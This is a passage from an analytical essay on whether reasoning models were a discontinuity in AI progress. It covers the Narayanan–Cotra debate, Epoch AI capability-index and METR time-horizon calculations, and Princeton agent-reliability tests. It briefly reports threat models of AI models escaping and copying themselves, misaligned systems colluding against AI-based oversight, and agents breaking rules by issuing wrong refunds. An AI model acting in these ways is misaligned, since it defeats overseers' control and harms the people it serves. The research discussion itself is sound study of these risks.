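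Their position on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, seems to have softened. The main text of the September 2025 guide says their framework would hold even then, because many limits on AI's power lie outside the technology. A footnote says the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement is achieved. In his 2026 keynote, Narayanan called the framework correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement as an example. He added that he wasn't losing sleep over it and that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. The condition is reasonable, but it makes the framework less useful for planning, because it gives little help in judging whether a discontinuity is coming.

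### Cotra's question about where change comes first

In a conversation published in the magazine Asterisk in April 2025, Ajeya Cotra had already asked Narayanan what would change his mind (Cotra and Narayanan, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*). Cotra, whose forecasts for 2025 appeared in the previous section, was then an adviser at Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder.

Cotra first addressed the speed limit on product development. She accepted that agents of the time needed a lot of training on each real-world job, but suggested that developers might train models on games, code and simulations, where data is easy to get, and find that the skills carry over to messier work. Narayanan agreed that this would be evidence against his view. He didn't see it happening with reasoning models, which were good at tasks with clearly right or wrong answers and seemed to be making AI's abilities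 more uneven.

Narayanan doubted that better reasoning could make up for a poor grasp of context, though he said an experiment could persuade him otherwise. He gave the example of playing rock-paper-scissors with a chatbot. He lets it choose first, sees its choice and wins every time, then asks why he is so good at the game. Chatbots typically answer that he can read robot minds. OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model, did somewhat better. Its answer correctly said that he was choosing moves to beat it, but still mixed up who was moving when.

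Cotra also questioned the idea that AI is already very capable and that making it reliable will take long, slow work. She suspected that AI lacked one or two abilities, particularly noticing its own errors and learning from little data, and that reliability could improve quickly once those reached human level. Narayanan replied that slow improvement was the most likely outcome but "not logically required". DeepSeek's model gives Cotra's suggestion some support, because during reasoning training it learned to stop and recheck its work without being shown how. But it learned this on problems with checkable answers, which is where Narayanan would expect it.

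She then asked why he thought progress would be continuous enough to give plenty of warning. Narayanan gave three reasons:

- He thinks progress is continuous by default.
- Researchers can help make it continuous if they measure the right things.
- Without continuity, policy has little to work with. He compared the resulting argument to a demand for costly preparations because aliens might land tomorrow.

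Only the first reason is a claim about how AI develops, and he offered little direct evidence for it. The second is plausible, since regular testing can turn what would have been a surprise into a visible trend, but only if someone runs the tests and the models don't improve too much between them. The third is a fair demand on anyone who wants expensive precautions, but being hard to plan for doesn't make sudden change less likely.

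Narayanan's safety argument depends more on gradual progress in capability than his economic argument does. In the same conversation, he said we should assume that every model can escape and copy itself, and should not rely on preventing this. If weak models spread first, society can build up defenses, much like an immune system, and strengthen them as models improve. If a barrier holds for years and then fails, the first model to escape may be a very strong one. This is a good reason not to depend on a single barrier. But the defenses can keep up only if each model is not too far ahead of the last, so a large jump would be a problem even without a barrier. Cotra also worried that powerful misaligned systems might cooperate with one another, in which case people couldn't rely on some AIs to keep others in check.

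Cotra's main objection was that she and Narayanan were asking different questions. She compared the difference to that between a universal quantifier in logic, which makes a claim about every case, and an existential quantifier, which makes a claim about at least one. Narayanan was asking when AI would have changed every job, which depends on the most cautious adopters, in fields such as medicine and law. Cotra was asking where the first explosive consequence would occur. That depends on the fastest users, and regulation and public taste restrain harmful or illegal uses less than helpful ones. The fact that electrification took decades to transform the average factory is weak evidence about when the first disaster with a new technology will happen.

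Cotra asked what should happen if a trial found that AI could guide random high school students through making the smallpox virus. Narayanan hoped that earlier tests would have shown the danger approaching, and he preferred to tighten controls on the necessary materials. When she pressed him, he said he could see some version of a pause in AI development being warranted if the evidence was strong enough and attackers couldn't use freely available models instead. For risks of this kind, he would therefore accept action on evidence of capability before any harm had occurred.

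Cotra most feared that effects would build up inside AI companies. A company could use its models mainly to speed up its own AI research and put only enough work into products to keep investors interested. Outsiders would see mediocre assistants for a few years, then a very general system that nothing on the market had prepared them for. Narayanan thought this unlikely because he believed much of the learning had to happen through deployment. He also thought the companies had already had to put more effort into products than they wanted.

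Cotra agreed that the future would be safer if AI needed huge amounts of data for each job, because harms would then appear in smaller forms first and people would have many chances to fix them. She said she would prefer that world but wasn't confident that we live in it.

### What would change Narayanan's mind

During the conversation Narayanan responded to several possible observations that would count against him.

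| Observation | Narayanan's response |
|---|---|
| Training on games or simulations carries over well to open-ended tasks | It would be "very much a point against the speed limit thesis" |
| Developers build a real-world skill mostly in a lab, such as driving or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client | This would be the most convincing kind of experiment |
| A small team makes an agent reliable enough for shopping or planning a wedding by letting it check everything repeatedly, even if it is too slow and expensive to sell | "Super convincing" |
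| AI companies defer to AI across broad areas, including team leadership, procurement and large sums of money | "Really strong evidence" |
| A general personal assistant works well out of the box in 2025 or 2026 | It would significantly change his assessment |
| Cyberattackers gain on defenders as AI improves | It would suggest a level of capability at which to consider slowing down |

The third observation is the most relevant to reasoning models because they improve their answers by using more computation. In April 2025 Narayanan had seen no sign that more computation alone could make AI systems reliable. If it could, he didn't expect the cost to keep impacts gradual for long. Outsiders can check the fourth observation only if AI companies disclose how they use their own systems, and both he and Cotra wanted rules requiring more disclosure.

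Narayanan, Kapoor and their colleagues have since tested a version of the first observation on AI research itself, and they describe the results in an August 2026 newsletter post, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. By then agents were making progress on research tasks with easily checked results. The team wanted to know whether they could also handle a question with no obvious test of success. It gave leading agents the main questions of two unpublished papers, with six days, computing resources and thousands of dollars of credit to answer them. The researchers who had written the papers then reviewed the agents' write-ups and rejected both results.

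The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. When their own automated reviews found problems, they mostly added caveats. The agents spent less than half of their credit in each run, although the instructions encouraged them to use it. So a shortage of credit did not hold them back, which fits Narayanan's doubts about getting reliability from more computation. Two papers are a small sample, though, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work. The team also acknowledged that Narayanan and Kapoor are known for their position in this debate, and had recruited collaborators who didn't all share it.

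The post argues that even better agents might not make AI progress explosive, because of Amdahl's law. This is a rule from computing about how much a process gains when only part of it gets faster:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on work that AI can speed up, and s is how many times faster that work becomes. If AI makes half of the research process a hundred times faster, the whole process becomes only about twice as fast. If AI speeds up 90% of the process by the same factor, the whole becomes about nine times as fast. The law supports the normal-technology view only if a large share of the work stays slow, and nobody yet knows how large that share is.

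### Attackers need not wait for adoption

A year after the debate, Narayanan and Kapoor conceded much of Cotra's point about harmful uses, in response to Derek Thompson's essay *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). Thompson admired the normal-technology essay and thought its economic half fitted the evidence, since American growth was average and unemployment was below 5% three and a half years after ChatGPT's release. But he asked what would follow if the view was wrong, and described the fear that self-improving AI could quickly develop capabilities that strain the economy, the law and government. He was especially worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and thought AI's unpredictable new abilities might justify extraordinary government action.

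Kapoor and Narayanan answered him that May in another Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They accepted that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI, which is slow. But they said their case about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability and on how well society prepares, and had never relied on slow diffusion.

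The 2025 essay argued that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model. A model that helps write a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is marketing a product or trying to steal a password, so email filters and browser protections do more good than a model that refuses to write emails. The 2026 essay extends this into a general case for resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm. For cyberattacks, that includes paying people who report vulnerabilities and using AI to find weaknesses in the systems of schools, hospitals and power grids. For biological attacks, it includes screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials.

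Kapoor and Narayanan prefer this to nonproliferation, which tries to keep dangerous capabilities out of most people's hands. They estimate that models anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions can't delay access for long. They also point out that software has long found vulnerabilities on a scale no human could match. Those tools were freely available, and defenders made good use of them because they had better access to their own systems.

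The precedent is encouraging, but Kapoor and Narayanan recall that early internet attacks completely upset the balance for a time, and that 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. They think AI might do this again and don't expect the transition to be smooth by default. They also admit that governments have invested too little in resilience, which needs legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, and they say the American federal government isn't known for being good at these things.

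Slow adoption gives society time to adjust to AI at work, but it can also put defenders at a disadvantage. A hospital has to find money for a better security tool, install it and train its staff, which Narayanan and Kapoor's own theory predicts will be slow. An attacker with the same AI model can skip most of those steps. Building resilience in advance would narrow the gap, but if a model makes attacks much easier within a few months, slow adoption leaves hospitals exposed for longer.

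## How large the jump was when measured against earlier trends

One way to measure a jump is to ask how long the earlier trend would have taken to cover the same ground. Take the rise from the previous best model to the new one, subtract what the old rate would have added in the meantime, and divide the rest by the old rate:

size of the jump in years = (observed rise − rise expected at the old rate) ÷ old rate per year

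Suppose a measure had been rising by 10 points a year, and a new model scores 25 points more than the best model of six months before. The earlier trend accounts for 5 of those points, and the other 20 equal two years of progress at that rate. If the gain beyond the trend is near zero, the new model scored about as well as the trend predicted.

Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, searched the history of technology for sudden jumps in measures that people had been trying hard to improve. According to Shah and colleagues, Grace's team found several jumps that equalled more than a century of progress at the previous rate. But the team had searched widely to find them, and Grace thought such a jump in AI was relatively unlikely.

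### The jump on a broad index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) suits this calculation better than any single test because it has no ceiling. In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, the best model before o1 was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scores 130.0. Anthropic released it on 20 June 2024. OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini on 12 September 2024. The smaller model, o1-mini, scores 136.6, slightly higher than o1-preview.

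That is a rise of 6.6 points in 84 days. Epoch AI estimates that non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year, which would have added about 1.4 points in that time. The remaining 5.3 points equal about ten and a half months of progress at that rate.

This figure is more uncertain than it looks. The 90% confidence interval for o1-mini's score runs from 133.0 to 138.0, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score has no margin of error because Epoch AI uses that model to fix the scale. The earlier rate is also disputable. Epoch AI separately analyzed the best models from December 2021 to December 2025 and found a rate of 8.3 points a year until April 2024 and 15.5 points a year after that. If the faster trend had already begun in April 2024, o1-mini was only slightly ahead of it.

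| Assumed earlier rate | Jump at o1-mini's central score | Jump across its 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 6 points a year | 10.5 months | 3 to 13 months |
| 8.3 points a year | 6.8 months | 1.5 to 9 months |
| 15.5 points a year | 2.4 months | none to 3.5 months |

The bottom row understates the jump, because Epoch AI fitted that rate largely to models released after o1. But even the top row gives a jump of about a year at most, which is tiny compared with the historical cases that Grace and colleagues found.

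Epoch AI also calculated the range in which the next leading non-reasoning model should fall 90% of the time. In mid-September 2024 the range was about 127 to 138, and o1-mini fell within it. The full o1, released in December, scored 142.7, when the top of the range was about 139. That score was more than 8 points above the middle of the trend, or well over a year of progress at the earlier rate. The evidence for a break therefore comes more from o1 and its successors than from the first release.

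### Why ARC-AGI-1 gives more than 50 years

The same formula gives a very large jump on ARC-AGI-1, the grid puzzles on which Chollet saw a step-function increase. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, a gain of about 1.25 points a year. Seven months after GPT-4o, o3-preview scored 75.7%, which was 70.7 points higher. At the old rate, scores would have risen by less than one point in those seven months, and the rest of the gain would have taken another 56 years.

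That number is not credible. Percentage scores stay near zero while a test is far too hard, so a straight line fitted to the early scores mostly reflects how hard the test was.

The ECI avoids this by assuming an S-shaped relation between ability and score, which Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*:

score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model scores 50%. The slope α is high when the benchmark's questions are about equally hard, because a small gain in capability then takes a model from failing most of them to passing most. A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores together.

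On ARC-AGI-1 alone, applying the S-curve reduces the jump from 56 years to about four and a half. On the curve's horizontal scale, GPT-4's 2% corresponds to −3.9, GPT-4o's 5% to −2.9 and o3-preview's 75.7% to +1.1. Models therefore gained about one unit in the 14 months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, then four in the next seven months. For the released o3, which scored 53% without special training on the puzzles, the jump is about three years. Even these figures are uncertain, because they rest on the difference between 2% and 5%, which is a handful of puzzles, and because GPT-3's score of zero can't be placed on the scale.

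The size of the jump depends just as much on the baseline. The calculation above compares o3-preview with OpenAI's earlier language models. Specialised programs had already scored 81% on a similar set of puzzles, and o3-preview's score was not a jump from theirs.

### A step and a steeper slope

A modest step can still mark an important change if progress is faster afterwards. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for this on four measures:

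- the ECI
- METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time
- an index that Epoch AI built from several mathematics benchmarks, using models' results on individual questions
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems

For the time horizon it used the logarithm, because a horizon that doubles at regular intervals then forms a straight line.

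Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure. One was a single straight line. Another used separate lines for reasoning models and the rest, which allowed both a jump and a change of slope. A third was a line that could bend at some date. The other five steepened continuously, ranging from a line with a slight upward curve to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a fixed date.

A flexible curve will always follow past data closely, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their predictions. It fitted each curve to the data up to a certain point, measured the error in its forecasts for later models, then added one more observation and repeated the process. It had decided in advance to give most weight to forecasts over six months. It also prepared the data in four ways, partly because a company that releases models more often can appear to be improving faster. The main conclusions held in all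 four.

Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. On those three, the pair of separate lines gave the best predictions, with reasoning models starting at a higher level and then improving two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. But several of the continuously steepening curves also did well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate, and the data don't rule out a smooth acceleration.

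In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, the trend line for reasoning models was at 137.3 on the day OpenAI released o1-preview, and the line for non-reasoning models was at 132.6. That step of 4.7 points equals about nine months of progress at the earlier rate. Since then the reasoning line has risen by 14 points a year and the non-reasoning line by 6, so the gap has widened by roughly 8 points a year. Within about seven months, the difference in slope had added as much to the gap as the step. If the non-reasoning line had continued to September 2026, it would have been about 20 points behind, and the step would have accounted for less than a quarter of that gap.

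For institutions that have to keep up, the faster rate of progress matters more than a one-off jump. A jump of nine months leaves them nine months further behind, but at the new rate the models make more than two years' worth of earlier progress every year.

WeirdML was the one measure that showed no sign of acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. The test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on such conditions. The result is weak evidence because the data include only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, which makes a break in the trend hard to detect. The three measures that showed acceleration consist largely of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress on other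 kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

### Did reasoning training cause the acceleration?

Some analyses date the start of the acceleration to the spring of 2024, before reasoning models existed, which suggests that they did not cause it. Epoch AI's analysis of models up to December 2025 put the most likely date of the change at 8 April 2024, five months before the release of o1-preview. The 90% interval is very wide, from March 2023 to 19 August 2024, but it still ends before that release.

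Ho and colleagues also found a break in April 2024, with progress 1.95 times as fast afterwards. But when they tested their method on artificial data with no acceleration, it still detected one 38% of the time on average. They recommend using the method to flag possible changes for further study. Epoch AI's later analysis gives somewhat better support for a real change. When Epoch repeatedly resampled the data, a line with a bend scored better than a single straight line 80 to 90% of the time, depending on the size of the penalty for extra complexity.

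The April date may be partly a product of the method. Epoch AI fitted two lines that had to meet, so the fit could not include a sudden step. If capability jumped in September and then grew faster, the joined lines could approximate the jump only by bending earlier, so that they were high enough by September. This could easily put the bend in the spring. Epoch AI's separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, when extended backwards, cross even earlier, in early February 2024.

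The scores of the non-reasoning models are harder to dismiss. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and almost a year later Claude 3 Opus scored only 126.5. Over the next twelve months, non-reasoning models rose 11 points, to 137.6 with GPT-4.5. Their average of 6 points a year therefore combines an almost flat year with one nearly as fast as the reasoning models' trend. The 2023 scores are uncertain by several points, so measurement error may partly explain the flat year. But if the true rate was 11 points a year by mid-2024, o1-mini's jump shrinks to a little over four months of progress.

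Something other than long written reasoning may therefore have sped up progress in 2024. Epoch AI notes that developers began using more reinforcement learning, more computation at inference and written chains of reasoning within the same few months, so its two groups of models differ in several ways.

Pairs of models that share a base come closer to an experiment. These are the ECI scores for four likely pairs, from Epoch AI's data:

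| Non-reasoning model | Reasoning model | Gain in ECI points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024), 129.1 | o1-preview, 135.8 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 133.1 | DeepSeek-R1, 139.7 | 6.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024), 134.3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 141.8 | 7.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (December 2024), 135.2 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, 136.2 | 1.0 |

DeepSeek's pair is the most informative because the company has described how it made both models and released them less than a month apart. The gain from V3 to R1 equals about a year of progress at the non-reasoning rate, and it may be an underestimate, since V3 had already been trained using an earlier R1. OpenAI and Anthropic have not confirmed that the models in their pairs share a base model, and Anthropic could have made other improvements in the four months between its two models. The gain in Google's pair was small, although the score for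 its non-reasoning model is very uncertain. The pairs make it likely that reasoning training caused most of the step, but they don't explain why progress stayed fast afterwards.

METR's time horizons also point to a change of slope rather than a large step. METR's original study found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In the METR data that Epoch AI used, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a horizon of 19 minutes in June 2024 and o1-preview had one of 22 minutes in September. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken less than two months, but it took nearly three. In October an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, still a non-reasoning model, overtook o1-preview with a horizon of 30 minutes. OpenAI's o1 reached 39 minutes in December. These estimates have wide margins of error, but none of them suggests that the leading models rose well above the old trend in the autumn of 2024.

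The faster growth came over the following year. The released o3 reached a time horizon of 91 minutes in April 2025, GPT-5 reached 137 minutes in August, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 289 minutes in November. According to Ho and colleagues, METR had already noticed that the doubling time might have fallen from seven months to four in 2024. METR's January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, estimated it at 89 days for models released since 2024.

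### A model in which progress soon levels off

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, interpret the same horizons differently. They think reasoning came along just as base models were running out of easy gains and kept the overall trend going. In their account a model's time horizon is a product of two things:

time horizon = γ₁ × base capability × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning capability)

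For a model without reasoning, the second bracket equals 1. Base capability and reasoning capability each follow an S-curve over time, growing exponentially at first, then slowing and finally stopping. The numbers γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. Because the two multiply, rapid gains in reasoning can make up for slow gains in base models. Ge and colleagues prove that a series of such technologies, each arriving as the last one slows, looks much like continuous exponential growth until the final one levels off.

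They fitted this model to METR's data on 15 leading systems, up to November 2025. In the fit, the S-curve for base models reached its midpoint in November 2024, shortly after o1-preview, and the S-curve for reasoning reaches its midpoint on 6 June 2026. Their forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, then flattens unless someone finds another breakthrough as large as reasoning.

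If they are right, progress would have slowed without reasoning models, but the jump formula assumes it would have continued at the old rate. Reasoning would then have contributed more than the formula shows, even though the overall trend contained no jump. However, the ECI scores don't show that gains from base models were running out by late 2024, since non-reasoning models had just had their fastest year.

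Ge and colleagues offer the model as a plausible alternative rather than a forecast. They had little data, tested the model only on the systems they had fitted it to, and admit that nobody has verified the multiplication it relies on. Their model fitted the horizons better than METR's exponential, but it had more parameters.

They also fitted a simpler model, a single S-curve for overall capability, with its midpoint in June 2025. That curve already looks wrong. An S-curve reaches half its final height at its midpoint, and the best time horizons in June 2025 were around 100 minutes, so this curve should level off at around 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 had probably passed that by November, although the lower end of its confidence interval is 109 minutes. METR later estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours.

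The two-part model is harder to check. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models reached that level before the predicted slowdown was due.

### DeepMind's case for approximate continuity

The calculations so far compare capability with calendar time. Google DeepMind's assumption of approximate continuity compares it with inputs such as computation and research effort. Shah and colleagues support that assumption with four claims:

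1. Large jumps are rare in any technology that many people are working hard to improve.
2. General AI capability, measured on broad sets of tasks, has tended to rise smoothly as developers scale up their models.
3. Sudden gains on single tasks do happen, but models almost never go from guessing to more than 90% correct in one round of scaling.
4. The specific reasons people have given for expecting future jumps are unconvincing.

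The first claim draws on the work of Grace and colleagues, and Shah and colleagues explain why jumps should be rare. When thousands of researchers work on AI, they divide it into many smaller problems. If progress requires solving all of them, a breakthrough on one leaves the others as bottlenecks. If different solutions can replace one another, overall progress is the sum of many contributions, and a single surprise adds little. Shah and colleagues say a radically different training technique could still bring a sudden improvement, but they consider this unlikely.

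Reasoning training looks like a mild case of that. The paper appeared in 2025, after o1, and mentions o1 as an example of the trend towards more general systems, but does not address whether o1 was a jump.

The evidence for the second claim has little bearing on reasoning models. One study that Shah and colleagues cite could predict scores on broad benchmarks to within 20 percentage points after a tenfold increase in training compute. Another predicted average error across 17 tasks to within one point, using models trained with a twentieth of the compute. But these studies looked at what happens when developers make the same kind of model bigger, whereas OpenAI changed the training method for o1. Shah and colleagues also warn that changes made after initial training can add a lot of capability at little cost, and that most studies of smooth scaling leave them out.

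On the third claim, they report that sudden gains on single tasks mostly stay below 50 percentage points. They found only a few cases of a model going from chance to above 90%, and the two they describe each followed a roughly tenfold increase in training compute. On the AIME mathematics exam, o1 scored 74%, 65 points above GPT-4o, with o1-preview in between at 45%. The gain from GPT-4o to o1 was larger than most of the sudden gains they report but smaller than the few extreme ones.

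Some sudden gains come from how a test is scored. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and a single mistake makes the answer wrong. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time solves 12% of such problems, and one that gets each step right 99% of the time solves 82%. This improvement would look modest if the test scored individual steps, but large if it scored only final answers. Shah and colleagues don't think this settles the matter, because people often care whether the whole task gets done.

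On the fourth claim, they take most seriously the argument that models might cross a threshold, such as a level of coherence in reasoning that makes many new abilities possible at once. They reply that other technologies also have thresholds but rarely make big jumps. Reasoning training does seem to have a threshold, since a model trained with DeepSeek's method could learn from a problem only if it could already solve that problem occasionally. Progress was quick once base models were good enough to do this.

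The step of late 2024 is harder to reconcile with approximate continuity than the faster trend that followed, because the reasoning training itself used little extra computation. During the later trend, inputs were growing rapidly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's reinforcement learning for o3 used about 10% as much computation as the initial training. For Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, it thinks the figure was between 10% and 100%. Models also used far more computation to answer questions. The faster trend may therefore reflect the greater computation put into a new method, which approximate continuity allows.

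The gains were broad. When Epoch AI compared reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts, only about a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement, and scores on most of the others rose by more than 5 percentage points. The benchmarks with little or no gain included a creative writing test and GeoBench, which tests whether models can tell where a photograph was taken.

Safety planning that relies on this assumption also needs past trends to give usable forecasts. Ho and colleagues found that a forecast made in September 2024 from the trend in the best models would have been slightly too low over the next year. But a forecaster who used the slower trend for non-reasoning models would have expected an ECI score of about 138 in August 2025, when GPT-5 scored 150. That error equals nearly two years of progress at the earlier rate, too much for a safety plan with a few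 months of margin to absorb.

### Whether capability can be measured at all

Every figure in this comparison depends on a point representing the same amount of capability everywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026) says in *General capability* that no measure of AI has this property. One degree Celsius is always the same amount of extra heat, but a student who gets 6 out of 10 in a mathematics test isn't 50% better at mathematics than one who gets 4.

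Lewis compares the ECI to IQ. Both rank test-takers sensibly, but the distances between scores depend on assumptions built into the method. On the ECI's S-curve, a rise from 27% to 50% on a benchmark is one unit of capability, and a rise from 27% to 88% is three. Other curves fit the scores about as well and would give different distances.

Lewis considers this a minor problem for the broad trend. He is more concerned that people design benchmarks to tell current models apart. If newer benchmarks spread small differences in ability over a wide range of scores, progress will seem to speed up when it hasn't. The ECI can correct for this only if every benchmark follows an S-curve of the same basic shape, which he doubts. He concludes that the 2024 acceleration, which appears in both the ECI and METR's horizons, may come from a flaw the two measures share.

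The ECI and METR's horizons may not be fully independent measures. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores, which use the same method as the ECI, account for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizons. This could be because both measure something real or because they share a bias.

Dividing the jump by the earlier rate of progress gives a result that still depends on the scale. The same ARC-AGI-1 scores gave 56 years on one scale and four and a half on another. Ranking the models is safer because it doesn't depend on the distances between scores. In Epoch AI's data, no non-reasoning model matched o1-mini until GPT-4.5, five and a half months later. On this measure too, the first reasoning models were ahead by months rather than years, though the margins of error are large enough that the lead could be shorter.

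The size of a jump can depend greatly on the scale used to measure it. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 5 points more than Opus 4.5 on the ECI, an ordinary gain. But Lewis points out that if capability were proportional to METR's time horizon, this one upgrade would have added more than all earlier AI progress.

Benchmark scores rose sharply again in 2026. In March, ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive environments that people can solve without training, and the best model scored 0.5%. On 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, or 99.9% with a different software setup that uses features designed by OpenAI. The jump formula doesn't work here because the benchmark was new and had almost no earlier trend to divide by.

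GPT-6 Astra scored 167 on the ECI. Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models, fitted to releases up to June, gives 165.3 for the model's release date, with a 90% range of 162 to 171. By that measure, the score was in line with the trend, and the slowdown that Ge and colleagues thought possible had not yet appeared.

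## Whether reliability rose with benchmark scores

The first reasoning models reached their benchmark scores months earlier than expected from the previous trend. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's effects will be slow, partly because a model may be able to do a task but not reliably enough for people to delegate it. Simple arithmetic can explain how this gap between capability and reliability arises and how it could close quickly.

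### How errors build up over a long task

Suppose an agent has to complete ten steps in a row and a single mistake ruins the result. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, and a mistake at one step doesn't affect the odds at the next, it completes the task with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes the task about 90% of the time.

| Success per step | Completes 10 steps | Completes 100 steps | Task length at 50% success | Task length at 80% success |
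|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | 7 steps | 2 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 69 steps | 22 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 693 steps | 223 steps |

A benchmark of single steps would show a rise of 9 points between the first two rows. On a 100-step task, the same change would raise an agent's success rate from almost zero to about a third. An agent can therefore score high on short tasks and still be useless for long ones.

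Fortune (2025) quoted Demis Hassabis as saying that a 1% error rate over 5,000 steps "compounds like compound interest" until the result is random. If mistakes could not be corrected, the chance of finishing would in fact be practically zero.

Mistakes are rarely independent in practice, though. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review, warns against multiplying the success rates of cooperating agents without evidence that they fail independently. Kahn (2026), in *AI agents are getting more capable, but reliability is lagging*, describes a chain of three medical AI tools with accuracies of 90%, 85% and 97% and a combined reliability of 74%. That figure is the product of the three rates, which is correct only if the tools fail independently. The share of cases with no error could be as low as 72% if no two tools ever failed on the same patient, or as high as 85% if their failures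 overlapped as much as possible.

An average score also doesn't show whether an agent can repeat its successes. Two agents could each score 60% on a benchmark, one by always solving the same 60% of tasks and the other by having a 60% chance on every task. If each agent attempted every task five times, the first would solve the same 60% each time, while the second would solve about 99% at least once but only about 8% all five times. A company could give the first agent the tasks it can do and leave the rest to people, but it would have to check everything the second agent did.

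### The Princeton reliability tests

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tried to measure such differences in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). Kapoor and co-author Narayanan are two leading proponents of the normal-technology view, and the study tested one of its premises. In *New Paper*, a post about the work, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan explain that they settled on their metrics before running the experiments so that their expectation of slow progress couldn't influence the choice.

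They took four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and divided them into twelve metrics:

- **Consistency** is whether repeated runs have the same outcome, follow similar steps and use similar resources.
- **Robustness** is how much of an agent's accuracy survives when tools fail, data formats change or a user words the request differently.
- **Predictability** is whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and is higher when it succeeds than when it fails.
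- **Safety** is how often an agent breaks rules and how serious the violations are. The team leaves this out of the overall score, because an average could hide rare disasters.

The final version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The team tested them on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions for a general assistant, many of which require browsing the web or working with files. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer requests for an airline and can change bookings or pay refunds in a simulated database. The team used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest. Each agent attempted every task five times. The team also tried five rewordings of each task and, in separate runs, made tools fail with a probability of 20%.

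Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily while reliability rose only a little. In the February 2026 preprint, Rabanser and colleagues found moderate reliability gains on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, and tiny ones on GAIA, a general benchmark. causaLens' *What makes AI Agents Reliable?* puts the yearly rise they found on GAIA at 0.21 for accuracy and 0.03 for reliability, both on a scale from 0 to 1. causaLens sells AI agents to businesses, but Kahn also reports that accuracy rose seven times as fast as reliability. He gives that figure for τ-bench, however, and says that reliability rose half as fast as accuracy on GAIA. He seems to have swapped the two benchmarks, since Rabanser and colleagues found less improvement on GAIA.

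Reasoning models were generally more reliable than non-reasoning models, but the gain in reliability was smaller than the gain in accuracy. They showed no significant improvement in predictability on GAIA or in consistency on τ-bench. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less, perhaps because they have more ways of solving a problem and don't always use the same one.

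The results also varied by type of failure. Agents usually coped when a tool broke down, but several lost a lot of accuracy on GAIA when the team reworded the instructions. Recent models broke fewer rules on τ-bench, where wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Kahn found it alarming that Gemini 3 Pro scored only 25% for avoiding catastrophic mistakes. That metric covers only the tasks on which an agent broke a rule, so it measures how serious the violations were, not how often they happened.

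### Problems with the reliability score

The team has since corrected one of its main metrics. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains that the preprint gave an agent zero for outcome consistency on any task where its five runs did not all end the same way. The new formula is:

outcome consistency = (2 × success rate − 1)²

An agent that succeeds in all five runs, or fails in all five, scores 1. Four successes out of five give 0.36, and three give 0.04. The preprint's scores ranged from about 0.30 to 0.75, while the tracker's now range from 0.55 to 0.87. The team also added newer models and stopped agents from finding GAIA's answers in a data file or on websites that host copies of the benchmark. Access to those answers may have inflated some of the earlier accuracy scores. The team's main conclusion did not change. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than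 their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA.

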